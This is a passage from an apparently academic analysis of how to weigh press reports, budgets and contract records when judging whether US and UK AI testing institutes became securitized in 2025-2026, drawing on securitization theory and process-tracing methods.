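Counting repeated accounts of one event as separate evidence can cause a much larger error. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the pause in CAISI's publications, Gizmodo summarized the article, and Senator Budd's letter cited it. A researcher who treated these as three separate halts would multiply the odds by 5 three times and, after including the threat language, reach odds of 167 to 1, or a probability of 99.4%. Fairfield and Charman advise treating similar stories from similar sources as one piece of evidence. They also recommend recording that evidence as "this source said that publication stopped" rather than "publication stopped",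 because the source may be mistaken or have a reason to mislead.

The reports about White House control of the centre are harder to separate. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a 12 October story from The Information, a news site, that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Reuters had not reached the White House or the Commerce Department, so its article is not separate confirmation. The Associated Press's November story about informal reporting may describe the same arrangement. The two accounts are partly independent because the Associated Press relied on two former officials and The Information cited a current White House official, but the former officials could have read the October story.

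Triangulation means checking a finding against sources whose errors have different causes. Budgets, job postings and contracts all leave out classified work, so agreement among them cannot show that there is little of it. An interview with a former official might reveal more about classified work than another public database would.

### Where the records agree and clash

| Country | Question | Records that broadly agree | Evidence that clashes |
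|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Did the 2025 renaming change the work? | The earlier loan and the contract notices suggest little change | IFP says the new mandate put more weight on national security and foreign AI |
| United States | Is security work growing? | The 2027 request and recent job postings suggest that it is | Congress has not approved the money, and the centre is not hiring |
| United States | Did security agencies gain control in 2026? | The June order and the withheld framework suggest that they did | Press reports put White House staff in charge of the centre |
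| United Kingdom | Did the 2025 renaming change the work? | Earlier contracts and job postings suggest little change | The cyber share of the contract sample rose |
| United Kingdom | Has AISI moved closer to intelligence agencies? | A minister's answer and the interim director's career show links | None of the 21 contract notices names such a partner |
| United Kingdom | Has AISI moved closer to the prime minister? | The letter to Burnham and the transfer to the Cabinet Office suggest that it has | AISI's website still placed it in DSIT in November |

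Some of these sources only seem to conflict. The American budget request covers next year and the careers page lists current vacancies, so both can be right. AISI's website was probably out of date. The disagreement about the American renaming matters more. The new mandate is evidence of what the commerce secretary wanted, while contract notices are better evidence of what the centre was doing. Staff could have taken months to act on the mandate, or used its language to continue with their existing plans.

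In Britain, the relabelling explanation passes its hoop test reasonably well because the subjects of AISI's work changed little. The institute's earlier vocabulary is another check. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that their distinction between safety and security was compatible with definitions the institute had published under its old name. Under their distinction, an attack that breaks a model's safeguards is a security failure even if it causes little harm.

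By that definition, the new name should have brought more work on safeguards. In the sample, contracts mainly about safeguards fell from three before the renaming to none after it. These counts are tiny, and AISI's own staff may have taken over the work, but the drop suggests that the official meaning of "security" changed more than the projects did. It does not establish the motive that the relabelling explanation requires. A researcher would need drafts of the announcement or interviews with the people who chose the name to do that.

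Relabelling does not explain the American changes of 2026, because they shifted authority as well as changing the terminology. Capability growth explains fairly well the timing of the June order and why its classified tests cover only cyber abilities. It explains less well why the NSA gained the power to designate models. The NSA has relevant expertise, but CAISI already tested cyber capabilities, and its agreements with companies allowed classified work.

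Agency rivalry could explain that choice. A White House official told The Information about coordination problems. A senior Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, or around April. If so, Cairncross already had a role in managing the centre when he reportedly told it to stop publishing in June. The pause then looks less like outside interference, even though the organization chart did not show his role. But a Commerce official has a reason to describe a loss of control as an invitation. Dated correspondence between Lutnick and the White House would help to settle whether he invited them or lost control.

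The secrecy of the review framework gives some support to securitization in the narrow sense, but the evidence remains concentrated in cyber and chemical-biological work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre's draft guidance, is also evidence against a wish to keep the whole subject secret, since it invites public comment on methods for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

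### Whether the threat is real

Securitization scholars might object that comparing official action with real capability misses the point of their theory, which *'Securitization' revisited* describes as "agnostic as to the reality of threats". In this view, evidence of danger cannot by itself explain why a community believes in a threat, because the community's interests and needs also shape that belief.

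The history of computer security gives this objection some support. The same article discusses research by Johan Eriksson, who asked why information technology became a security issue only in the late 1990s, even though people had known from the beginning that computers were vulnerable. The vulnerability alone could not explain the timing, because it had existed for decades. Eriksson studied Sweden and found that the ways of describing the threat had originated in the United States.

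This is a good reason not to assume that real danger explains a security turn, but a causal study still has to take danger into account. If models become more dangerous while ministers give alarming speeches, a study that leaves out the increased danger will attribute to the speeches changes that might have happened anyway. Guzzini (2011) argues in *Securitization as a causal mechanism* that securitization research relies on causal mechanisms in practice, although the Copenhagen School often left its position on explanation implicit. *'Securitization' revisited* also allows that facts that don't depend on people's beliefs can help explain why a community sees a threat.

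A researcher has to establish what the models could do, what officials believed about them at the time and what officials did in response. Officials may overreact to a weak model or miss a dangerous one, so the briefing they received is better evidence of their beliefs than a capability test published later. Companies may gain from making their models look powerful, and testing institutes may gain from making them look dangerous, so it is better to judge capabilities by comparing results from several organizations that used the same test on successive models.

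Comparing fields can also help test whether capability growth explains securitization. If models improved about equally at cyberattacks and at manipulating people, but only the cyber work came to involve security clearances and intelligence partners, capability growth alone would not explain the difference.

Another test is whether arrangements outlast the danger that prompted them. If the NSA adopts the clearance rules it is reportedly considering for cryptography research, and keeps them long after engineers have replaced the weakened encryption, the original danger alone will not explain why the rules remain.
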